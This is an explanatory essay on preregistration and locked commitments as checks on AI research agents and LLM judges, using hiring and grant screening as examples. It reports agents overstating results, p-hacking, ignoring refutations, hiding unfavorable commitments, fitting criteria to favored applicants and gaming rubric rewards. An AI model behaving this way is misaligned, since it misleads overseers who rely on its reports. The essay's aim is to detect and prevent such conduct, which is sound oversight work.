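There is some evidence that a written plan reduces the spread of agents' estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. However, the test used only one team's method and one famous dataset, and in pilot runs some agents had recited published findings about the data instead of analyzing it.

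An agent with a plan could still exaggerate what it found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents overstated these results in their write-ups. If an agent had registered its baseline, its measure and the improvement that would count as a success, a program could have written the sentence reporting the outcome, and readers would have known how the research went, though the research itself would have been no better.

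### What goes into the registration

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies in which people experiment on AI agents, for instance to see how the agents negotiate. Most of the template also suits studies that agents carry out. The last column below applies it to the employer's question.

| Part of the plan | What the template requires | The employer's study |
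| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Exact model version, settings, and limits on tokens, time and retries | One named version, two hours |
| Instructions | The full prompt, word for word | Includes any hint about the result the employer wants |
| History | Prompts and models already tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis | Three prompts, tried on made-up records |
| Main test | Outcome, statistical test and decision rule | Still employed after 365 days, with dismissals counted as leaving. The test "predicts" staying only if the 95% interval for the gap between high and low scorers is entirely above 5 points |
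| Exclusions | Which records or responses to drop, and what to do about failures | Drop anyone hired less than a year ago |
| Robustness | Every variation to run, with a promise to report them all | With and without part-time staff |
| Exploration | Which analyses only generate hypotheses | Everything else |

The prompt history matters because someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the expected answer. Vaccaro doesn't consider this misconduct, since developing a prompt is a normal part of the work, but readers need to know about it. A dishonest researcher can still lie about the history.

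To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested nine models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull an estimate toward it. She varied the model, the prompt, the question and other details to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the index she used, zero means no anchoring and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero to above 1. That range probably exaggerates the freedom a researcher has, because each version used only one of five questions and few people would publish a result from a single question. But a researcher could still have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

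### Who holds the plan and when the data open

For the employer's study, the whole procedure could work like this.

1. Draft without the data. The agent receives the question, a description of each variable and made-up records in the same format as the real ones. It writes its hypothesis and its analysis code, and debugs the code on the made-up records.
2. Register. Software sends the plan, the code and the prompt to someone with no stake in the answer, who returns a dated receipt. A researcher could use a public registry instead.
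3. Open the data. The software releases the real records only when it has the receipt, and it runs the registered code before the agent can do anything else.
4. Log everything. The computer system, not the agent, records every command and result, including crashes and abandoned attempts.
5. Explore. The agent can now analyze the records however it likes. The software marks the output of the registered code as confirmatory and everything else as exploratory, and states how many exploratory analyses the agent ran.
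6. Test what turned up. If the agent notices that the test predicts staying only among younger staff, that becomes the hypothesis of a new registration, which the agent tests on next year's hires.

Code that worked on made-up records often fails on real ones. Vaccaro's template allows for this with staged plans, where a researcher registers rules such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, lengthen the context by 500 tokens." The employer could also register what to do if a tenth of the test scores are missing. If the agent changes the plan because of a problem nobody foresaw, it should log the change and run both versions if it can, since people with registered plans often departed from them without saying so.

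Current systems fall short on logging. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems that automate some part of research. The developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. A reader can use published code to repeat the final analysis, but not to find out how many other analyses the agent tried first.

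Some economists doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when experiments are cheap. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who argue that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be," because anyone who distrusts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes an undisclosed search easy, and that reviewers seldom have time to test the alternatives. The reply seems right about reviewers, but the objection is stronger for an employer who has the data and the agent and could ask for every reasonable analysis.

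Even then, the employer would have to decide what the results mean. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes using Claude Code to reproduce a study and extend it with many alternative analyses, and raises the question of what a reader should conclude from them. If 70% of the analyses show that the payroll test predicts staying, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that it does, because the analyses are neither independent nor a random sample. A registered rule for combining them would at least stop the agent from choosing how to summarize them after seeing the results.

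### A public registry for hypotheses from AI

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems file every hypothesis in a central, machine-readable registry before they start a simulation or an automated laboratory test. Human researchers complain that registering is extra work, but an agent would need only one automatic request to the registry's server, so skipping it would probably be deliberate.

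Registering the hypotheses of AI research agents has a precedent in Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. Ding and colleagues note that Adam belonged to a line of systems that logged their hypotheses and the origin of their results in machine-readable form.

A shared registry could be more useful for agents than for people because agents tend to have the same ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models to propose new hypotheses that built on published papers, then used a diversity measure to estimate how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

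Suppose 20 laboratories use agents that propose the same false hypothesis, and each laboratory tests it once. At least one will probably get a significant result even if they all follow their plans, just as a single researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses probably would. A reader who sees the one success can discount it only if the other 19 tests are on record.

The registry would therefore have to collect results as well as hypotheses. *Research-grade AI*, from the Berkeley research-transparency group BITSS, warns that most results from preregistered studies never reach a published paper, so they are missing from the papers that models train on. Bisht and colleagues hope that records of failed attempts would help fill this gap, but they acknowledge that getting everyone to agree on one registry and use it would be difficult.

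### Registering an analysis for the next model

Sometimes a language model produces the data. The employer might have a model read exit interviews and label each person's reason for leaving, then count the labels. Withholding the interviews until the plan is ready would help, but a researcher who already has them can adjust the prompt until it produces the desired labels.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop a procedure on current models and register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model that any developer releases afterwards. The rule has to be clear enough for an outsider to apply, so it should name the model families, set limits on things like price and the share of unusable answers, and cover what happens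 if a company launches a new family.

A researcher who registers a test before a model is released can't look at the model's answers first, and anyone can compare the registration and release dates. Unlike most ways of hiding information, this doesn't depend on somebody keeping a secret. The exceptions are developers' staff and early testers, who can use a model before its release. Thomas and colleagues registered their test on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, so it must already have been running inside xAI.

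The researchers tried the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, and none were AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should have picked the second day about half the time. The researchers used 20 models and 11 configurations, which varied the wording, the examples, the randomness of the output and whether the model saw one item or ten at once. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether each successful hack also worked on the next model that gave usable answers.

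| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Share that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |

In the preregistered part of the study, six of the seven configurations that had hacked GPT-5.4 failed on Grok 4.20. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researchers simulated a cheat who registered the most promising configuration. It blocked at least 50% when all the models came from one company, although some of those groups were very small.

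In the review task, hacks that had worked once worked again 26% of the time, while about 12% of all usable combinations of model and configuration succeeded. Searching beforehand therefore still gave the cheat some advantage. In the diary task, the rates were 27% and 24%, so searching gained almost nothing.

But many of the diary "hacks" were probably luck. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about three times in ten. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. So the protocol is good at removing flukes, but less is known about how well it works against a prompt that exploits a bias many models share.

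Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have worked. Five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration hacked Grok 4.20, so someone who searched after its release could have picked one of them. For a registration on a random day in the study period, the median wait for the next eligible release was only 10.3 days. When the researchers created real effects in the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did.

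The protocol would not help with the employer's original question, which has to be tested on new data. Whether the payroll test predicts staying depends on company records and a statistical formula, and registered code gives the same answer whichever model runs it.

### Should agents try to refute their claims instead?

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that the greater need is for tests that could prove a claim wrong. A programming agent gets better by running its code and seeing it fail. An agent that keeps reanalyzing one dataset gets no such correction, because each new analysis only adds another explanation the data might support. They want agents to focus on trying to refute claims, and journals to treat a result as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Such checks used to take too much work to require, but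 agents that can produce analyses in bulk can produce objections the same way.

A serious criticism of relying on registration is that it does not correct a flawed analysis plan. If healthier people both take more vitamin D and suffer less depression, an analysis that ignores their health will give the wrong answer even if it was registered and followed exactly.

Their own demonstration, however, shows why refutations need registering too. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first agent estimated that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant link (p = 0.855).

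On the same scale, the second agent estimated a rise of 0.005 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect that small, so it had not refuted the first agent's result. An agent told to attack a claim can p-hack toward a null result as easily as another can p-hack toward a positive one, unless it has to state beforehand which test it will run, how precise the test will be and what result would count against the claim.

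Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system in which an agent designs a series of tests of a hypothesis. It converts each result into an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect, whatever the earlier tests showed. Multiplying the e-values gives a running total with a useful guarantee:

P(the total ever reaches 1/α | no effect) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the agent can keep testing until the product of its results reaches 20, and the risk of a false positive stays at or below 5%. Suppose three tests give 4, 0.5 and 6. The product is 12, which is short of 20. If the agent left out the second test, the product would be 24, and the agent would announce a discovery. So even this method, which lets an agent choose each test in light of the last, needs a log that the agent can't edit.

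Agents may also fail to act on a refutation. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and changed their conclusions after a refutation in only 26%. With a registered decision rule, a program can mark the claim as failed regardless of what the agent writes afterward.

POPPER reanalyzes existing databases, but Fa and Culjak argue that agents ultimately need new experiments. The employer would also need one if it has hired only people with high scores on the payroll test. In that case, its records can't show whether people with low scores would have left sooner, however the analysis is planned. The employer would have to hire some low scorers as well, chosen at random from otherwise qualified applicants, and register before the first of them starts work how large a difference in departures after a year would count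 as evidence.

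## How commitments fail and how each failure shows

A match between a model's choice and its commitment doesn't prove that the model followed its criteria. The criteria may have fitted either applicant, or the employer may be looking at the one commitment out of twenty that happened to match. An overseer can spot some of these failures by reading the commitment. Others show only when someone counts the commitments, changes the applications or compares many decisions.

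### Commitments that fit any answer

A commitment can name sensible criteria and still not determine a winner. In an example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), someone asks how to get to campus. One answer offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is brief and recommends a single option. Each answer meets two of the rubric's four criteria, but the rubric gives no weights. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if options and cost carry 70% of the weight, and loses by the same margin if they carry 30%.

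Their test for this works on any rule that adds up weighted scores. Take every set of weights the commitment allows, and find the smallest and largest lead that A could have over B. The commitment determines a winner only if both numbers have the same sign. In the payroll example, A has 8 points for experience and 4 for education, and B has 5 and 9. If experience has weight *w*,

A's lead = 3*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 8*w* − 5

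Suppose the model committed only to counting experience for more than education. Then *w* can be anything above 50%, and A's lead can be anything from just over −1 to 3 points, so either applicant could win. Committing to a weight between 65% and 75% would have been enough, because A would lead by 0.2 to 1 point. The commitment doesn't have to give an exact weight, as long as every weight it allows produces the same winner. But nobody knows how narrow the range must be until the applicants have been scored, which is a good reason to commit to a single number.

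Models often fill such gaps without mentioning it. Pan and colleagues told six open models, which answered without reasoning, which of two responses did better on each of five criteria. The models were to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, they were to answer that there was no winner, and the instructions told them not to go by the majority of criteria. All six models answered correctly whenever the criteria didn't conflict. In the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a model picked the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the two, and that response always did better on more criteria than the other.

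Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot recover a weight that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, read the text of the responses in 200 conflicts, each in both orders. When the prompt included the rule, it never named a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named one in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all 400) it stated no assumption about which criteria mattered more.

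The employer can test whether a commitment is too vague by asking a second reader to work out the verdict from the criteria and the recorded scores, without seeing the model's choice or explanation. The reader may answer that the commitment does not settle the verdict. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* uses the term "producibility" for a similar standard in science, which is whether a plan is detailed enough for someone else to carry out the study.

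A language model is a risky second reader. If it resolves conflicts by majority, as the six judges did, it may pick the same winner as the first model even when the commitment supports neither option. The employer should include a few cases that the commitment clearly leaves open and check that the reader notices. If the rule is numerical, a program can do all of the second reader's work.

Even a definite rule can depend on vague terms. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe models that settle on one reading of a term that has several legitimate readings. One of their examples is hiring software that takes an employer's broad description of whom they want and returns a scored shortlist. The software has replaced the employer's standards with its own, but the result looks neutral.

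To catch this, the second reader has to score the applications too, but readers may well disagree. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which several people rated pairs of AI responses on three criteria and picked an overall winner. When the researchers applied a fixed rule to a person's own ratings, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The figure rose to 28.8% when they applied the same rule to the average ratings of three other people.

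Small changes in wording can help. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) splits any criterion joined by "and" into separate items, so the judge never has to decide how to score a response that meets only half of it.

The main remedy is to declare the trade-offs, but this leads to more mistakes in close cases. In another dataset of human ratings, a rule that named a winner only when no criteria conflicted settled 78% of comparisons and contradicted the rater's overall choice 0.9% of the time. Requiring each of the four criteria to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 2.5% of comparisons, but the rule contradicted the rater in 3.9% of those. An employer who must hire someone can accept that risk or send the unsettled cases to a person.

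### Several commitments, one opened

Suppose a company wants to show that its model can predict how applicants will do on the payroll test. Before the test, the model commits to one of 20 equally likely score bands, so a guess has a 5% chance of being right. Afterwards, the company reveals a commitment that names the correct band. This is fairly impressive if the model made only one commitment. But if it made 20 independent guesses and the company hid the other 19, the chance of at least one correct guess was 64%, the same as for the researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses. With 45 guesses, it is 90%. The company can guarantee a correct guess by having the model make 20 commitments that each name a different band. A yes-or-no question needs only two commitments, such as "she will stay for a year" and "she will not."

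A company can make many commitments and reveal only one that turned out to be correct. That commitment will pass inspection because its date and hash are genuine. The failure shows when there are more commitments than decisions, or when some commitments were never opened. Readers who know the total number of commitments can discount the success, since 20 guesses that each have a 5% chance of being right produce one correct guess on average.

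For this reason, an outsider should issue one numbered slot for each decision before the model starts, and count any slot still unopened at the deadline as a failure. This rule also penalizes honest mistakes. If the company's software crashes and loses the random value needed to open a commitment, the outsider cannot tell whether the company lost the value or is hiding a prediction that went wrong.

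An outside archive that holds a plan can still allow revisions. The psychology archive PsychArchives lets researchers change a plan before they have access to the data, according to the user guide *Update your preregistration*. The archive creates a new version with a new date and normally keeps the old one on record, so readers can see how many versions there were.

Drafting several commitments is harmless if the choice among them comes before the model sees the case. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics, drafts five and keeps the one that best separates strong sample responses from weak ones. The employer could test draft rubrics on old applications in the same way. This becomes selective opening only if the employer chooses the rubric after seeing which new applicants each one favors.

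### Criteria chosen to favor a known answer

Someone who can guess how a choice of criteria will affect the result can rig it with only one commitment, by choosing criteria that favor the result they want. Maziarz calls the scientific version of this preregistered p-hacking, or pre-hacking, and argues that even an ideal plan, followed exactly, would not prevent it.

The argument's premises are that researchers gain by publishing results that differ from the existing literature and that results depend on small choices about how to run a study and analyze its data. If so, researchers have a reason to preregister whichever design they expect to give a new result. They will report each plan honestly, but the literature will fill up with preregistered studies that contradict each other.

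Maziarz gives the example of older antihistamines, some of which cause a dry mouth. If the control group takes sugar pills, patients who get a dry mouth can tell they are on the real drug, and may feel better for that reason alone. A placebo that also causes a dry mouth would remove this advantage, so a company that wants a large effect can preregister a trial with sugar pills.

A design that favors a positive result can be legitimate. Maziarz also mentions trials of the cancer drug trastuzumab that enrolled only patients with a biological marker and reported large effects. A later trial that left out the patients most likely to benefit found no significant effect. Testing a drug on the people it is likely to help is good medicine, as long as nobody claims that it works for everyone. Pre-hacking and sound planning can produce the same document, so readers cannot tell from the plan alone which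 one produced it.

A model can also write criteria that favor an applicant it already leans toward. If it has read both applications, it can settle on an answer before writing anything, as Zhang and colleagues found with arithmetic. Or a recruiter may have mentioned that a former colleague with an MBA is applying. The model then gives advanced degrees half the total weight, scores both applicants accurately and picks the colleague. The choice agrees with the commitment, and the second reader reaches the same result.

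This failure shows when the criteria change along with the facts about the favored applicant. The employer can rerun only the commitment step, this time saying that the former colleague has ten years' experience but no MBA. If the weight on advanced degrees drops, the model is fitting its criteria to the person, as people did with male and female candidates for police chief in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments. The weights will vary somewhat even when the facts stay the same, so the employer needs many runs of each version.

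If the employer can't hide the biasing information, it can apply every reasonable set of criteria and see how often the winner changes. Maziarz suggests such analyses as one alternative to relying on preregistration. If the employer considers any weight from 50% to 75% reasonable for experience, B wins in the lower half of that range and A in the upper half. The drawback is that the employer still has no winner, but it has learned that the decision depends on the weight given to experience, and it can settle that question openly. It also has to decide which weights are reasonable, preferably before it knows whom they favor.

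### Deviations that help and deviations that flatter

Plans sometimes need to change. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens argues that a deviation can make a test less severe, but can also make it more severe or make the conclusion more valid. He lists five reasons to deviate, and the table applies them to the employer.

| Occasion | Example in hiring |
| --- | --- |
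| Unforeseen event | Half the pages of an application are missing |
| Error in the plan | The weights add up to 110% |
| Missing information | The rule does not cover a placement that may have been unpaid |
| An untested assumption fails | The rule treats every year as full-time, but one applicant worked two days a week |
| A supporting hypothesis is false | The rule relies on the payroll test, but the questions leaked beforehand |

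A model that has committed to comparing two applicants by their test scores should ignore the scores if it learns that the test leaked. But a model could also start looking for problems with the test only after its preferred applicant did badly, and dropping the test would then be self-serving. The employer can check for this by swapping the two applicants' scores and running the decision again, to see whether the model still drops the test when doing so helps the other applicant.

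Self-serving changes form a pattern over many decisions. Suppose the model deviates in ten decisions, and nine of the changes help the applicant from the more famous university. If each change were equally likely to help either applicant, nine or more of the ten would help the one from the more famous university only about 1% of the time. The employer should check whether there is an innocent explanation, such as less famous universities issuing less detailed transcripts.

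All of this requires a good log. Willroth and Atherton (2024) provide a template for scientists in *Best Laid Plans*. Each entry gives the plan's original wording, what the researchers did instead, the type of change, the reason for it, when it happened and how it might affect a reader's interpretation. A separate part lists *unregistered steps*, which are decisions the plan left open. In the payroll example, the entry for B's placement could look like this.

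- Original wording: "one point for each full year of paid payroll work"
- What the model did: counted a placement year that may have been unpaid
- Type: unregistered step, scoring of experience
- Reason: the application does not mention pay
- Timing: after the model had read both applications
- Effect: B's total is 6.6 instead of 6.0, so B wins instead of A

The last two lines are the most useful. If the model took a step after it could work out the totals, and that step changed the winner, a person should decide whether to accept it. The employer can skip entries that had no effect on the outcome, which will be most of them. Willroth and Atherton also recommend reporting the result of the original plan next to the new one, which takes a model almost no extra work.

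Reporting deviations honestly also seems to do scientists little harm. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how deviations would affect their view of a paper, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). Disclosed deviations averaged 3.3, and undisclosed ones that a reviewer discovered averaged 1.3. The survey went to 170 people, and those who answered may care more about openness than most.

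A long list of changes to a plan is mainly a problem for the reader. Rubin is right that nobody can state a plan's exact error rate once it allows changes, and a long list makes even a rough judgment hard. Willroth and Atherton note that readers may then choose to treat the study as if it had no plan. An employer could set a limit beforehand, such as three changes that affect the totals, after which a person would make the decision.

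### Wrong commitments that stick

A model can also follow its commitment too closely. Claesen and colleagues point out that sticking to a flawed plan is bad statistical judgment. People do it partly out of pride or to look consistent. Models seem to have a similar tendency, though presumably for other reasons.

Armstrong (2026) measures it in *Written Once, Read Differently*. He put an answer in a model's mouth, making it seem that the model had just answered yes or no to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" He then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding, and compared the two conditions:

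coupling = log-odds of yes after a yes − log-odds of yes after a no

He tested 22 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 3,600 pairs of questions. He didn't ask the models to be consistent, yet the planted answer shifted the next one in every model. A yes made another yes more likely for some pairs and less likely for others. Removing a single direction from the model's activations left at most 17% of the effect.

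The planted answer contains no information about chess, so it should not affect a model's view of the game. But in the main experiment, the model was playing a person answering a survey. Someone who calls chess a sport may well hold related opinions, so part of the shift could come from the model playing its role accurately. Armstrong also tested the models as ordinary assistants, which is closer to the employer's case.

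*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) finds that a model is less likely to change its first answer when it can see that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see it and 31.3% when it could not.

In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral questions, GPT-4o committed to a judgment 90% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own past judgment, and 29% of the time when the prompt presented it as someone else's suggestion. Two other older models also showed large gaps. The gap was much smaller in five newer models, so this problem may be fading.

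These results suggest treating criteria and provisional choices differently. The model should see its criteria when it decides, because the employer wants it to stick to them. If the model has also recorded a provisional choice, the software can store that choice without showing it to the model again, or pass the decision to a fresh copy of the model. If the model does see its provisional choice, a matching final choice is weak evidence that either is right. Hiding the provisional choice requires an extra run, and a fresh copy may interpret a vague criterion differently.

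The employer can test whether a model is locked in by planting a bad commitment, such as a rule that gives points for application length, and seeing whether the model objects or quietly follows it. A commitment can also include conditions for abandoning it, but these give the model more chances to make self-serving changes, so each use should be logged.

### Criteria that emerge only from cases

Sometimes nobody could have written the right criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers use a tool to check how well a model extracted the names of things from tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria only by grading, so the criteria changed as they worked. The researchers call this *criteria drift*.

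Some developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted their existing ones. One had a rule about hashtags, then noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike," and was no longer sure what the rule should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this developer said. Another showed lock-in, admitting to giving a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

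Criteria can drift for reasons other than learning. Two developers began with the rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun. After seeing many outputs break it, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. They may have realized that the first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. Shankar and colleagues observe that the criteria came to depend on the outputs being evaluated, and doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time.

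Models appear to be worse than people at learning from cases. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), ten experts, ten lay users and five models wrote criteria for advice on nutrition or algebra, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. A dietitian added a criterion to exclude diets that one output recommended and she considered potentially harmful. The models mostly turned features of the outputs into requirements. One required a clear statement of a cereal's sugar content only after reading an output that included one. The models are now old and the prompts were minimal, but a model that revises its criteria while reading an application could easily end up requiring whatever that applicant has.

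The employer can avoid much of this by developing the criteria on old applications, having a person revise them, and locking them before the new applications arrive. *Rubricon* automates a similar process. It checks how often sample responses meet each criterion and removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can satisfy.

A short list of criteria can omit important ones that the system had already generated. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) reports on a system that wrote criteria for reviewing documents in business deals. On four test tasks, its full pool of candidates covered 87.6% of the criteria in expert rubrics. Its 60 top-ranked candidates covered only 34.9%, although a different 60 from the same pool would have covered 87.6%. A model judged the matches, and four tasks is a small sample, but the system evidently had trouble identifying which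 of its candidates mattered.

If the employer notices an important criterion after the real applications have arrived, it can add the criterion in a new version of its list and score every applicant again, including those it has already rejected. Teachers who change a grading scheme halfway through a pile of essays have to regrade in the same way. Rescoring takes time, but it stops a new criterion from applying only to the applicant who prompted it.

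### When training rewards agreement

Rewarding a model whenever its answer agrees with its commitment might make the model principled, but it would also make agreement much less informative.

Suppose that 70% of a model's choices are good, and that 95% of its good choices and 25% of its bad ones agree with its commitments. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3.8 and raises the employer's confidence in a choice from 70% to 90%. After training, 99% of good choices and 97% of bad ones agree. The ratio falls to 1.02, so seeing agreement leaves the employer's confidence at about 70%, even though the rise in the overall agreement rate from 74% to 98% looks like a great improvement.

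Training can raise agreement by making choices follow the criteria more closely or by making the criteria easier to satisfy. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which happened, and either can happen without the model intending it. Related evidence suggests that training on a measure can improve it far more than the quality it is meant to measure. For example, the training that Hase and Potts tried improved the score on planted cues far more than accuracy on ordinary questions.

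Rubric-based rewards have a similar weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows how a response can earn a good score because the rubric lacks a criterion that would catch a factual error, or because a criterion is too loose to exclude a wrong answer. Training pushes a model toward whatever scores highest, so a check that scores most responses correctly can still fail if it is wrong on the top-scoring ones.

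An employer can cause this problem without training anything. If it tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest agreement rate, it has selected for agreement just as a reward would.

The warning sign is agreement that rises while other measures stay flat, such as accuracy on the payroll test or the second reader's success in deriving the verdict. The best remedy is to use the comparison only to measure, and keep it out of training and the choice of prompts. This means developers give up a training signal that might have made their models more consistent. The employer usually has to rely on the developer's account of what went into the training.

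### More trust than the record deserves

Even a protocol with none of these faults can do harm if people read too much into it. Only the result of the comparison can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A note that the model committed to its reasons in advance sounds reassuring but can't help with this, because it comes with every answer.

The nearest precedent is preregistration badges in psychology, which can give readers the same false comfort. Yet the editors in Willroth and Atherton's survey were fairly realistic. On average they guessed that 82% of preregistered studies deviate from the plan and that 55% report at least one deviation, compared with 93% and 59% in Claesen's sample. These editors know the practice unusually well, since they preregister 60% of their own research on average. They also said they check papers against the preregistered plans only 65% of the time,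 and only 9% said their journals tell reviewers to check.

There seems to be no published experiment on whether people trust a model's answer more when its reasons were registered, or whether any extra trust is deserved. In Hong and Roth's study, ordinary explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. Registered reasons are also explanations, so they could have the same effect, and their official appearance could make it worse.

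False assurance would show up as people accepting more wrong answers when they can see that a record exists. The employer can reduce this risk by showing managers the result of the comparison instead of a badge, for example "B scores 0.2 points higher under the rule; one unregistered step changed the winner." The result takes longer to read than a badge, and some managers will ignore it.

The table lists a sign, a remedy and the remedy's main cost for each failure.

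| Failure | Sign | Remedy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague commitment | A second reader cannot derive the verdict | Declare weights and define terms | More errors in close cases |
| Selective opening | More commitments than decisions | One numbered slot per decision | Honest crashes count as failures |
| Criteria fitted to an answer | Criteria change when the favored applicant's details do | Hide the applicants, or try all reasonable criteria | There may be no clear winner |
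| Self-serving deviation | Changes mostly help one side | Log each change and its effect | Long logs to read |
| Lock-in | The model follows a planted bad commitment | Hide provisional answers; allow logged exits | Extra runs and more deviations |
| Criteria missing until cases arrive | New kinds of mistake that no criterion covers | Pilot on old cases; rescore everyone after a change | Time, and old cases may differ from new ones |
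| Learned conformity | Agreement rises but accuracy does not | Keep the comparison out of training | A lost training signal |
| False assurance | People accept more wrong answers | Show the result of the comparison, not a badge | More to read |

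## Putting a protocol on trial before relying on it

Even after fixing every fault in that table, an overseer has to run the model on the same cases with and without the protocol to find out whether the protocol improves the model's verdicts.

Suppose a research funder wants an LLM judge to screen grant applications. The judge can advance an application to a human panel, reject it, or refer it to a person if it cannot decide. The funder worries that the judge will favor famous universities. The trial described here is an illustration with invented results.

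### Four ways to reach a verdict

The funder takes 300 sound applications from its archive, 20 from each of 15 funding calls. It edits half of the applications to break one of their call's written rules, such as the time limit on projects, so it knows which ones the judge should reject. It then makes two versions of each application that differ only in whether they name a famous university or a little-known one.

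The judge screens both versions under four procedures, called the arms of the trial, and starts a new conversation each time.

1. Answer, then explain. The judge reads the application, gives a verdict and then writes its reasons.
2. Reason, then answer. The judge reads the application, reasons and then gives a verdict.
3. Commitment. The judge sees only the funding call. It writes down its criteria, their weights and the score needed to advance, and software locks this record. The judge then reads the application, scores it, reasons and gives a verdict.
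4. Sham commitment. The judge writes criteria, weights and a passing score for choosing a conference venue, and software locks that record too. It then reads the application, reasons and gives a verdict.

Some flaws are too subtle to help the funder choose between arms, because the judge misses them in every arm. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted 42 kinds of flaw in six real British proposals and had a small open model review them. The model caught 21.2% of the flaws overall, with about 41% of mismatches with the funding call caught but only 6% of problems with clarity, such as unexplained acronyms.

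The funder should therefore run a small pilot first. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for papers, data or a CV. In their pilot, every model approved every request, so no bias could show. When the models had to choose between two people, the three large ones favored requesters from poorer regions and the two small ones favored those from richer regions. A pilot can show the funder whether its judge ever rejects anything, and in which direction the university's name biases the judge's decisions.

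### Why the sham is needed

If the commitment arm's verdicts differ from those of the arm that reasons and then answers, the criteria themselves may not be the cause. The commitment arm also has an extra step, a formal reminder that criteria matter, and about 1,000 extra tokens of text, any of which might change the verdicts.

Research on extra text mostly concerns accuracy, and the results are mixed. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, found that wordier reasoning helped models a little, but filler of the same length produced none of that gain. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered two small models' performance by up to 17% and 20%. The funder can't tell from either result how extra text affects a judge's interest in universities, so the funder has to measure it.

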